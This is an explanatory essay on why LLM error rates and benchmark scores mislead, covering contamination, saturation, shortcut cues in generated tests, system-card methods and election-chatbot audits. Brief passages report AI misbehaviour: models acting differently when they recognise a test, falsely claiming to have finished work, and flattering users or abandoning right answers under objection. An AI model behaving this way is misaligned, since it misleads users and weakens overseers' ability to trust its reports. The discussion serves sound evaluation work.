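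Finding a question on the web doesn't show that a model trained on it, and a search can miss copies that did reach the training data. The researchers also estimate that contamination raised scores by about 4 points. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring it, by multiplying accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4. With a reported accuracy of 74% and 13.8% contamination, the largest possible gain is 4.2 points, so they in effect assumed that the models had memorised nearly every flagged question.

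A second experiment tested how much the models depend on wording. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 other MMLU questions, from six subjects, in two ways. One version paraphrased the question in different words, and the other described key things instead of naming them. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B on the original questions and both rewrites. With the indirect wording, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points in law (from 63.5% to 43.7%) and by the same amount in ethics, compared with 2.1 points in history and 5.1 in mathematics.

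The paper also reports an average fall of 7.0 points across the six models and no fall for GPT-4o, but both figures are probably wrong. With 16 questions in each of six subjects, every score should be a multiple of 1/96, and all but two are. The exceptions are the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the original wording, which are multiples of 1/17 and so seem to come from a different set of questions. The results by subject imply that these two models averaged about 69% on the original wording and lost about 15 points, which would make the average fall for all six models about 11.5 points.

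Part of that fall may be because the new questions were harder. When the wording is indirect, the model also has to work out what the description refers to. This extra step explains little of the average fall, because accuracy had already fallen by about 9.5 points with the plain paraphrases. But a paraphrase can also spoil a question by changing its meaning. Law depends on exact terms, and the ethics questions ask whether a character's conduct is clearly wrong, which a small change of wording can alter. The paper describes no human check of GPT-4o's versions. With 16 questions in a subject, three spoiled questions could lower accuracy in that subject by almost 19 points.

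Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing new questions of the same kind, which no model has seen, and rewording them in the same way. If rewording lowered accuracy by 15 points on the old questions and 10 on the new ones, familiarity would account for about 5 points of the fall. Reddy M and Karmakar instead compared subjects and argued that accuracy fell most where contamination was highest. Their own results give little support for this. None of the law or ethics questions came from the 15 subjects they list as most contaminated, and the humanities, which include ethics, were the least contaminated category.

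In a third experiment, the researchers hid a word of the question or one of the wrong options and asked the models to supply it. They concluded that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation. For hidden words, they compared the models' success rate with 0.002%, the rate expected from picking words at random from the whole vocabulary. But someone who has never seen a question can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

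The results for DeepSeek-R1 are especially doubtful. The model never reproduced a hidden word or option exactly, yet it partly matched 76.6% of the hidden options. It answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The paper takes this to mean that the model had memorised the gist of the questions. But a program that failed to separate the model's final answer from its written reasoning would produce the same pattern.

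MMLU's questions are almost certainly in many models' training data, but these experiments don't show how much that raises scores. AA-Omniscience allows a cleaner comparison, because its makers published some of its questions and kept the others private. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the two sets. The correlation was 0.991, and the models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

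If the two sets are equally difficult, this result shows that publishing the questions didn't raise the typical model's score by several points, but a few models could still have gained. If five of the 86 had gained 10 points each on the public questions, the average would have risen by only 0.6. The correlation would barely change either, because it mostly reflects the wide range between weak and strong models. The comparison also can't detect training on material that resembles the test, since that would raise both scores. The result also provides little evidence about MMLU, which has had years longer to spread across the web.

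### Scores that reach the ceiling

SimpleQA shows how a test stops separating the best models. Fan and colleagues point out that GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1% of its questions correctly with web search. About 3% of the test's items are faulty, so a model that was always right would score about 97%, which leaves better models less than 2 points to gain. The 3% is an estimate, and if the true figure were 4%, less than 1 point would remain. A score well above 97% would be a warning sign, because the model would have to reproduce some of the test's mistakes.

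This state, called saturation, depends on how the test is run as well as on its questions. Without web search, the same model got 40% of SimpleQA wrong, so the test could still distinguish between models that answer from memory.

On a saturated test, most questions no longer help distinguish between leading models. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, the blogger NinjaHawk (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 four attempts at each of 2,336 questions from established science, mathematics and general knowledge tests. The model got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time, which left only 78 for a project meant to detect small changes in its ability.

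Test makers can remove the questions that models no longer miss, as Artificial Analysis did when it replaced AA-Omniscience with version 1.1. Most models' scores fell as a result, although the models hadn't changed. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong, for a net score of 40 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). If the makers remove 300 questions that all the leading models answer correctly, the model has 400 right and 300 wrong, and its net score falls to 14. A second leading model with 680 right and 320 wrong falls from 36 to 9. The order stays the same, but the gap widens from 4 points to nearly 6.

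The method can be unfair if the test's makers use only some models to decide which questions to remove. Those models lose some of the points they got by luck, because questions they happened to get right are removed. Models not used in the selection keep more of their lucky points, so they may look slightly better than equally good models that were used.

### Choosing a model by its score

A developer can inflate a score without training on the test questions, by choosing the best of several versions of a model. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests each on the same 1,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of 0.95 points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 100 would score about 2.4 points too high. Real versions of one model tend to miss the same questions,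 so the effect is usually smaller.

New questions remove this advantage because the winning version's luck doesn't carry over to them. They don't help if that version relies on a shortcut and the new questions contain the same cue. The comparison of public and private questions on AA-Omniscience is evidence about selection as well as contamination, because choosing versions by their results on the public questions would also have raised the public scores above the private ones.

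### Old weaknesses that fade and others that grow

A test of known failures also becomes outdated because developers work on those failures. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) measured how long such failures last. They retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 language models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend by release date and compared its value at the end of September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

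| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; inventing references; giving up a right answer when the user objects |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing names of software packages; hallucinating about niche subjects |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring one's own output as a judge; matching praise to the user's preference; picking "random" numbers unevenly |

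Published rates of invented citations can become outdated. In 2023, 55% of the citations that ChatGPT produced for short literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a citation, although some other models still do.

A Russian news report on the study, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, gives an average lifetime of about 16 months for the weaknesses that had faded. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem, while a stereotyped description of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. The average understates how long a typical weakness lasts because it leaves out those that had not faded. According to the same report, about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible after two years.

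When newer models pass a test that earlier models failed, they may still have the weakness it exposed. Developers can train models on well-known examples, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". A failure can also change form. On HalluHard's research questions, for example, models with web search mostly cited real papers, but often for claims those papers didn't support. A test for invented references would miss these errors.

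Queen and Zou started from published findings, so their method could show old weaknesses growing but couldn't discover new ones. Other studies found models that improved in one respect and got worse in another. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that the share of generated code that is both working and secure rose in every family of models it tested. But the newest proprietary models got worse at avoiding one flaw, in which a program reads memory beyond the end of its data.

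An average can hide such a change. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two generations of Qwen models that answer questions about images. From the older model to the newer one, errors involving references fell from 38.5% to 19.5%, while errors of detail rose from 26% to 44%. The average for knowledge errors stayed at about 27%.

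Slow publication adds to the problem. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compare language models, and the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. Turner's *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026) gives the example of an April 2026 paper that found doctoral students better than generative AI at several kinds of exam question. The paper tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its result may be sound for GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence about the models students now use.

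### Private and regularly replaced tests

A private test keeps its questions, or at least its answers, off the web. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave held-out tests more weight "to prevent gaming" in its Intelligence Index, a ranking that combines several tests. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test, as saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of version 5 of the index, released in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

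However, keeping test questions private prevents outsiders from checking them for wrong reference answers or misleading cues. The protection is also incomplete, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's servers sends the questions to the developer. A buyer therefore has to trust that the test's makers have checked the questions and that the developer doesn't keep them.

Renewing a test can change the ranking of models. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered version 4 of the index in fourth place and lost that place within about a week, when version 5 came out. Its distance from the leading model grew from 3 points to 12. The public tests may have inflated its earlier score. Version 5 also added two benchmarks, revised three and removed three others, so the model may instead be weaker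 at the new tasks. Comparing its scores on public and private questions of the same kind would help to show which explanation is right.

Other test makers keep replacing their questions. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests. FreshBench, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, uses recent text and asks models to predict events. A model can't have memorised a question and answer that appeared only after its training data ended.

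A test should be dated by when its answers first became known, which may be earlier than the date on its source. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Selecting trials by the date a registry posted their results did not prevent leakage, because the models recognised most of the trials and recalled many of the outcomes. A simple statistical baseline also benefited from leakage, because one of the registry fields it used recorded the outcome. When the outcomes came after the training data ended, the best model's AUROC was about 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which indicates some skill but less than the earlier results suggested.

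Replacing questions makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose one model scored 80% on last year's questions and a newer one scores 75% on this year's. If a third model scored 78% last year and 70% this year, the new questions are about 8 points harder for that model. Adding 8 points to the newer model's score gives 83%, which suggests that it is ahead of the first. This adjustment assumes that the new questions are harder by the same amount for every model, which is less likely the more the test's content has changed.

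Some methods of renewal deliberately make the questions harder. Zhou and colleagues used a program to alter existing questions and images, for example by adding irrelevant text, appeals to authority or distracting backgrounds. This made the average prompt about 17 times as long. Models hallucinated more on the altered questions, but this doesn't show they had memorised the originals.

### Tests written by a program

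A program can generate new test questions on demand. CLADDER, an example from 2023, tests reasoning about cause and effect. Its program picks a type of problem, a diagram of what causes what, and a set of probabilities, then turns these into a question in ordinary language and calculates the yes-or-no answer. Because it can produce a new set of questions for every test, memorising old ones shouldn't help.

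Models can still learn patterns in the questions the program generates. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 CLADDER questions and looked for such patterns. Many of the questions ask whether a treatment makes an outcome more likely. Comparing outcomes with and without the treatment generally isn't enough to answer this, because people who choose the treatment may have been healthier to begin with. The causal diagram shows how to correct for such differences. In CLADDER's questions, however, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains the word "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer. This holds even for some questions that include as many as seven probabilities.

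The researchers trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions. It got 87% of other CLADDER questions right, about as many as current language models. They also fine-tuned four open language models that had scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion, which is consistent with their learning simple patterns. New questions from the same program contained the same cues, as in a held-out test, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

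Clarke and colleagues then tested whether frontier models use the information that causal reasoning requires. When they removed the background conditions, the causal diagram or both, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to almost 0% across 100 attempts.

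These results show that a high CLADDER score is poor evidence of causal reasoning, but they don't prove that the models learned its patterns from published examples. Someone without a causal diagram may reasonably assume the simplest case and compare the two probabilities. Someone without any probabilities may rely on common sense about the things named in the question, although some CLADDER questions use nonsense words or unrealistic relations.

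The comparison with another test, CounterBench, is also hard to interpret. The frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing, while the random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1%. The two tests therefore share some surface patterns, which the frontier models don't seem to use, at least on CounterBench. For models this strong, chance-level scores could also result from a fault in the answer key or in how the researchers ran the test.

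Clarke and colleagues suggest three remedies. Test makers could build a generator whose patterns also hold in the real world, though the researchers think this unlikely unless real systems supply the data. They could keep the generator and its output private. Failing that, they could report the score of a simple model trained on the public questions alongside every result. For CLADDER, a language model's 90% would then appear next to the random forest's 87%, and readers could see how little the difference proves. An earlier study had rated CLADDER among the tests least open to such shortcuts, so a generator that passes one check for cues may still produce others.

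### What fixed tests do well

A fixed test gives every model the same questions, which makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and score 90% and 88%. On 60 of the questions, only one model is right: the better model on 40 and the other on 20. The 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If each model had answered a different random set of 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 2.7 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. Matching the precision of the shared test would take more than three times as many questions.

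Fixed tests also take less work, because their makers write and check the questions only once. Human checking is slow. Two students needed around ten hours to check claims from ten HalluHard answers.

Repeating the same questions can reveal whether a developer has changed a model without changing its name. NinjaHawk runs the 78 selected questions on Claude Opus 5.5 every day. The model's accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. The standard error of each change was 1.8 points, so a fall of about 4 points would have been noticeable. The same fall on these 78 questions would have lowered the score on the full pool of 2,336 by only about 0.1 points.

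*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which covers chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, reports that the same model endpoint showed the opposite behaviour when the researchers retested it two months later. Saturation and contamination matter less for detecting such changes, as long as the model still gets some questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. The model also has to remain available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts papers published after the developer had withdrawn the model they describe. Nobody can rerun those tests, even with the original questions, unless the developer released the model's weights.

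## Measuring errors in real use

Test makers choose the questions even when they renew a test. A company can estimate its model's error rate in use, E(Q), more directly by checking a sample of the answers the model gives customers. It then doesn't have to assume that results on P carry over to Q. The estimate still depends on how the company draws the sample and who decides which answers are wrong.

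### Sampling conversations by group

The company first decides which requests the error rate will cover, such as every question about orders and refunds that customers sent through its website in November. Including greetings and thank-you messages would lower the rate without making any answer more accurate. The company also decides what counts as an error, for example a response with at least one false statement about an order or the company's policy.

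The company then divides the conversations into groups and takes a random sample from each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Grouping is most useful when the groups probably have different error rates. A program can do the sorting. Its mistakes don't bias the overall estimate as long as the company uses the same groups to draw the samples and to calculate each group's share of the traffic. Poor sorting only makes the groups' error rates more alike and the estimate less precise.

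Staff next establish the right answer to each sampled request from order records and the policy in force that day. They should do this before seeing any automatic grader's verdict, and they should record the cases they can't settle. The overall error rate is then the sum of each group's error rate multiplied by its share of the traffic:

r = Σ W_g × r_g

with a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(Σ W_g² × r_g × (1 − r_g) / n_g), where W_g is the group's share, r_g its error rate and n_g the number of answers checked.

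Suppose common requests make up 90% of the traffic and rare ones 10%. Staff check 500 answers to each kind and find 5 errors among the common requests (1%) and 60 among the rare ones (12%). The estimated overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.1%, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Without the weights, the rate would come out as 65 errors in 1,000 answers, or 6.5%.

A simple random sample of 1,000 conversations would have had a margin of error of 0.9 points, so the grouping hardly improves the overall estimate. It helps much more with the rare requests. A simple random sample would have contained only about 100 of them, and their error rate would have had a margin of 6.4 points instead of 2.8.

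The margin formula is also rough when staff find very few errors, as they did among the common requests. Methods designed for small counts put the overall rate between about 1.4% and 3.3%, a range that extends further above the estimate than below it. If staff check several answers from one conversation, the range should be even wider, because errors within a conversation tend to occur together.

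The company then repeats the exercise with a new sample each month. The difference between two months has a margin of about 1.2 points, so a rise from 2.1% to 3% could easily be due to chance. To reduce that margin to half a point, staff would have to check about 2,800 answers from each group every month.

### Correcting many automatic labels with a few human ones

An automatic grader can check far more answers than people can, but it makes mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, combines the grader's labels with a small number of human ones. The grader labels every answer, people label a random sample of the same answers, and the difference between the two sets of labels in that sample corrects the overall figure:

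r = (share of all answers that the grader flags) + (share that people flag in the sample − share that the grader flags in the sample)

Suppose a grader flags 2.3% of 100,000 answers as false. People check a random sample of 1,000 and find that 20 (2.0%) are false. The grader flagged 18 of those and 5 true answers, or 2.3% of the sample. It therefore overestimated the sample's error rate by 0.3 points, and subtracting that from its rate on all 100,000 answers gives an estimate of 2.0%. The human labels alone give the same estimate, but with a margin of error of 0.9 points instead of 0.5. Without the grader, people would have to check about 2,700 answers to reach a margin of 0.5 points.

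The method helps here because the grader and the people disagreed only 7 times in 1,000. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of true answers would disagree with the people about 51 times. The combined estimate would then have a margin of 1.4 points, wider than if the company had ignored the grader. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the grader's labels less weight when they are less informative. With this less accurate grader, the best weight is about 0.27, which reduces the margin to just under 0.8 points.

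Unlike Rogan and Gladen's correction, prediction-powered inference doesn't assume that the grader is as accurate on real traffic as on an earlier calibration set. If the grader is too harsh on obscure subjects, the method corrects for this, because the human sample includes those subjects about as often as customers ask about them. But the method treats the human labels as correct. If people overlook a tenth of the false answers, the estimated rate of false answers will be about a tenth too low, no matter how many answers the grader checks.

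### Errors that are missing from the data

Many companies rely on complaints instead of a random sample, but customers can report only the errors they notice. Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers in a month, of which 200 are glaring and 800 are plausible. Customers notice half of the glaring errors and 5% of the plausible ones, and report a tenth of those they notice. The company receives 10 reports of glaring errors and 4 of plausible ones. If a new model makes half as many glaring errors and twice as many plausible ones, reports fall from 14 to 13, while errors rise from 1,000 to 1,700.

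It may also take time to find out whether an answer was correct. If a model tells a customer on 30 November that a refund will arrive by 20 December, nobody can check the answer for three weeks. If a company counts unchecked answers as correct, recent months will look better than older ones. It can avoid this by calculating every month's error rate after the same delay, such as 60 days, but then it learns of a new problem two months late.

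Privacy limits which conversations anyone can check. The usage-based forecasts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and excluded conversations containing images or other media. People who opt out may ask about different things. If 30% of a company's customers opted out, and the model was wrong 6% of the time for them and 2.1% of the time for everyone else, the company would measure an error rate of 2.1% when the overall rate was 3.3%.

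Outside evaluators usually can't see private conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about its models is therefore often available only to the company itself.

### Alarms for changed requests

Checking answers takes time, so some companies also monitor the requests themselves. A program compares this month's requests with last month's, using a distance measure such as the one in LENS, and raises an alarm when the difference is large. If rare requests have risen from 10% to 20% of traffic, and the error rates are still 1% for common requests and 12% for rare ones, the company can immediately recalculate its overall error rate as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 12% = 3.2%.

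Such an alarm can't detect concept shift. If the company shortens its refund period and customers keep asking the same questions, the error rate rises but the alarm doesn't go off. To detect the errors, someone has to check new answers against the current policy, or rerun a set of questions whenever the policy changes.

An alarm can also go off for changes that hardly matter. With a million requests in each month, an increase in rare requests from 10% to 10.2% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it raises the expected error rate only from 2.1% to 2.12%. The threshold is better set by the effect on errors than by statistical significance.

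### Difficult cases in system cards

Developers have the conversations that outsiders lack, and they publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In 2025, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.5% for GPT-5-thinking on representative ChatGPT traffic. The hallucination section of the GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, instead uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. In these conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, made errors slightly less often than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors much less often.

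OpenAI describes these conversations as especially prone to hallucination and not representative of overall use. The sample also leaves out errors that users didn't notice. To the extent that the conversations came from GPT-5.5, the comparison favours the newer model, because the sample overrepresents questions that GPT-5.5 consistently gets wrong and omits those that only the newer model gets wrong.

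The card's tests of harmful content also use difficult conversations from real traffic. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models didn't handle well, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It also ran the models without the additional safeguards used in its products. The results can show whether one model handles these cases better than another, but not how often users will encounter a bad response.

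The choice of difficult cases can greatly affect how large an improvement appears. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares a new voice model, GPT-Live-1, with its predecessor on two sets of spoken prompts. One came from real users who had agreed to share their audio. OpenAI generated the other from its safety policies to cover rare and borderline situations. The table gives the share of responses that did not break the policies, for the old model and then the new one, in the six categories that both sets cover. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

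| Category | Real prompts | Synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 96% → 97% | 76% → 97% |
| Illicit behaviour | 74% → 97% | 63% → 97% |
| Mental health | 90% → 90% | 57% → 84% |
| Personal data | 96% → 96% | 90% → 97% |
| Emotional reliance | 88% → 82% | 72% → 91% |
| Self-harm | 89% → 96% | 72% → 98% |
| Average | 89% → 93% | 72% → 94% |

The average improvement was 22 points on the synthetic prompts but only 4 on the real ones. For emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the model for support, the score rose by 19 points on one set and fell by 6 on the other, a fall that was not statistically significant. OpenAI says that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users persistently try to steer the model towards unsafe responses. Good results on clear, constructed cases may therefore not carry over to real use. Neither set can be used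 to estimate how common bad responses are, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts for both.

Later cards still rely on flagged conversations. The hallucination section in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is about a page long and deals only with cases flagged by users. The same is true of the section in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (late October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

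### Forecasts from past conversations

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI also uses real conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave. OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation and describes it as taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last response and having the new model write another. An automatic grader then labels the new responses, and their rate of bad behaviour is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI can compare the forecast with the rate in real traffic.

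OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol responses would break its harassment policy, and that violations involving sexual content would rise from 0.05% with GPT-5.5 to 0.07%. It called a change significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time. It did not correct for the number of categories, so among ten categories with no real change, it would flag about one by mistake on average.

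Detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% at that level of significance requires roughly 80,000 conversations for each model. People can't check that many, so the forecasts depend on automatic labels, which OpenAI says may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

To test how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the resulting rates with those in the original responses. The median rate was off by a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the procedure.

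*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared forecasts for GPT-5.4 with later results. It reports that when a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Models may recognise a test and behave differently in it, but the paper also reports that they showed signs of this about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real use.

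Replaying a conversation can't show how people would have reacted to the new model, because the user's messages reply to the old model's responses. If people bring harder questions to a better model, its mix of requests will also differ from the one in the simulation. Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change files and other data, so OpenAI has another model simulate the results of those actions. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to tell real records of coding work from simulated ones, it picked the simulated one 42% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

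### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's figures

A published rate can also depend on details of the test that readers can't see. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and changed several of the announcement's figures within a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, an article in Fortune, traced the changes through archived copies of the page:

| Version of the page | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
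|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |

The older model hallucinated about 2.9 times as often as Astra according to the first and last versions, and 4.7 times as often according to the middle one. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. It said the changes were fixes meant to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. But noise of a few points would be about as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate, so readers would need the margin of error to interpret either figure.

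Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of items. The margin of error depends on that number. For a rate of 4.2%, it is 1.8 points with 500 independent items and 0.4 points with 10,000. The researchers also said that developers can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores. The reporting doesn't show that OpenAI did this with the hallucination rate, and the company restored the less favorable figure.

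The card's contents suggest that the 4.2% comes from the test on flagged conversations. If so, it isn't comparable with GPT-5-thinking's 4.5%, which was measured on representative traffic, and the similarity of the two figures isn't evidence that nothing improved in a year.

Other figures in the announcement changed because of how OpenAI had set up the model. The company raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then told Fortune that it might reverse the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Later that month, OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI told Forlini that late changes are normal before a launch, but that companies should explain what changed in a test when they revise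 a score.

### Easy questions asked repeatedly

Outside testers can't sample private conversations, but they can put their own questions to the products that people use. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has done this every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its benchmark, covers ten weeks of asking leading AI models the same questions. Full Fact's staff manually assessed the repeated responses to 22 of these questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the responses for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on contested questions.

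Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several presented rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. Repeating the questions over time is well suited to finding outdated answers, because it shows how long a chatbot's answers stay out of date after a policy changes. However, asking 22 questions on 70 days produces 1,540 answers from each model that still cover only 22 questions. If a model were consistently wrong on two of them, its error rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%.

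Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of 18 models on a larger set of 544 easy prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions. The best five models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When passing a family required consistent success across repeated attempts and all four versions, those five models passed between 80.5% and 92.4% of the families, and another model passed only 18.6%.

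Part of that drop comes from requiring several right answers in a row. If errors were independent, a model that was right 98% of the time would give four right answers in a row 92% of the time, and sixteen in a row 72% of the time. The stricter score is useful to a company whose model processes orders without supervision, since the company needs every answer to be right, while the single-attempt score is more useful to a customer who asks one question.

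Neither score shows how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models had failed on it at least once in four attempts and a failure would seem shocking. In the news report *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the best model and concludes that it still gets about one easy question in thirteen wrong. But that figure describes families of four prompts, which the researchers had chosen because models sometimes fail on them. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so a company whose customers send only text would probably see far fewer of these errors.

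### Tests of voting information

Before the US elections of November 2026, several groups tested chatbots on election questions, and two found very different error rates. States United, an American nonprofit, compared answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries with official state sources in *AI and Elections* (2026). In September and October 2025, it collected 497 responses in six states and found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it collected 402 responses, nearly all about three of those states, and found no errors.

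The products probably improved, but the 0% error rate is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Around 2 February, in the middle of the second round, Google began replacing many of its written answers on elections with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which contain no statements that could be false. The researchers also counted incomplete answers separately from errors, so a misleading answer could count as accurate. ChatGPT, for example, left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

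Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a broader study, in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and the share rose to 90% when Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources as failures. This study and States United's asked different questions and tested different sets of products, so the difference between these results and States United's 0% doesn't show that chatbots got worse after February.

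*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the research group ISD, tested six developers' default consumer models on the same 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, for a total of 400 responses per model. Fifteen were ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote, and five raised disputed claims. Because each model answered the same questions in both languages, a reader can tell a weakness in Spanish from a difference in subject matter.

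A model's error rate may depend on whether testers use its public website or its interface for software developers, because it may have different instructions, search tools or safeguards on each. Testers can check for a difference by asking both the same questions on the same day, and they can publish the two error rates separately.
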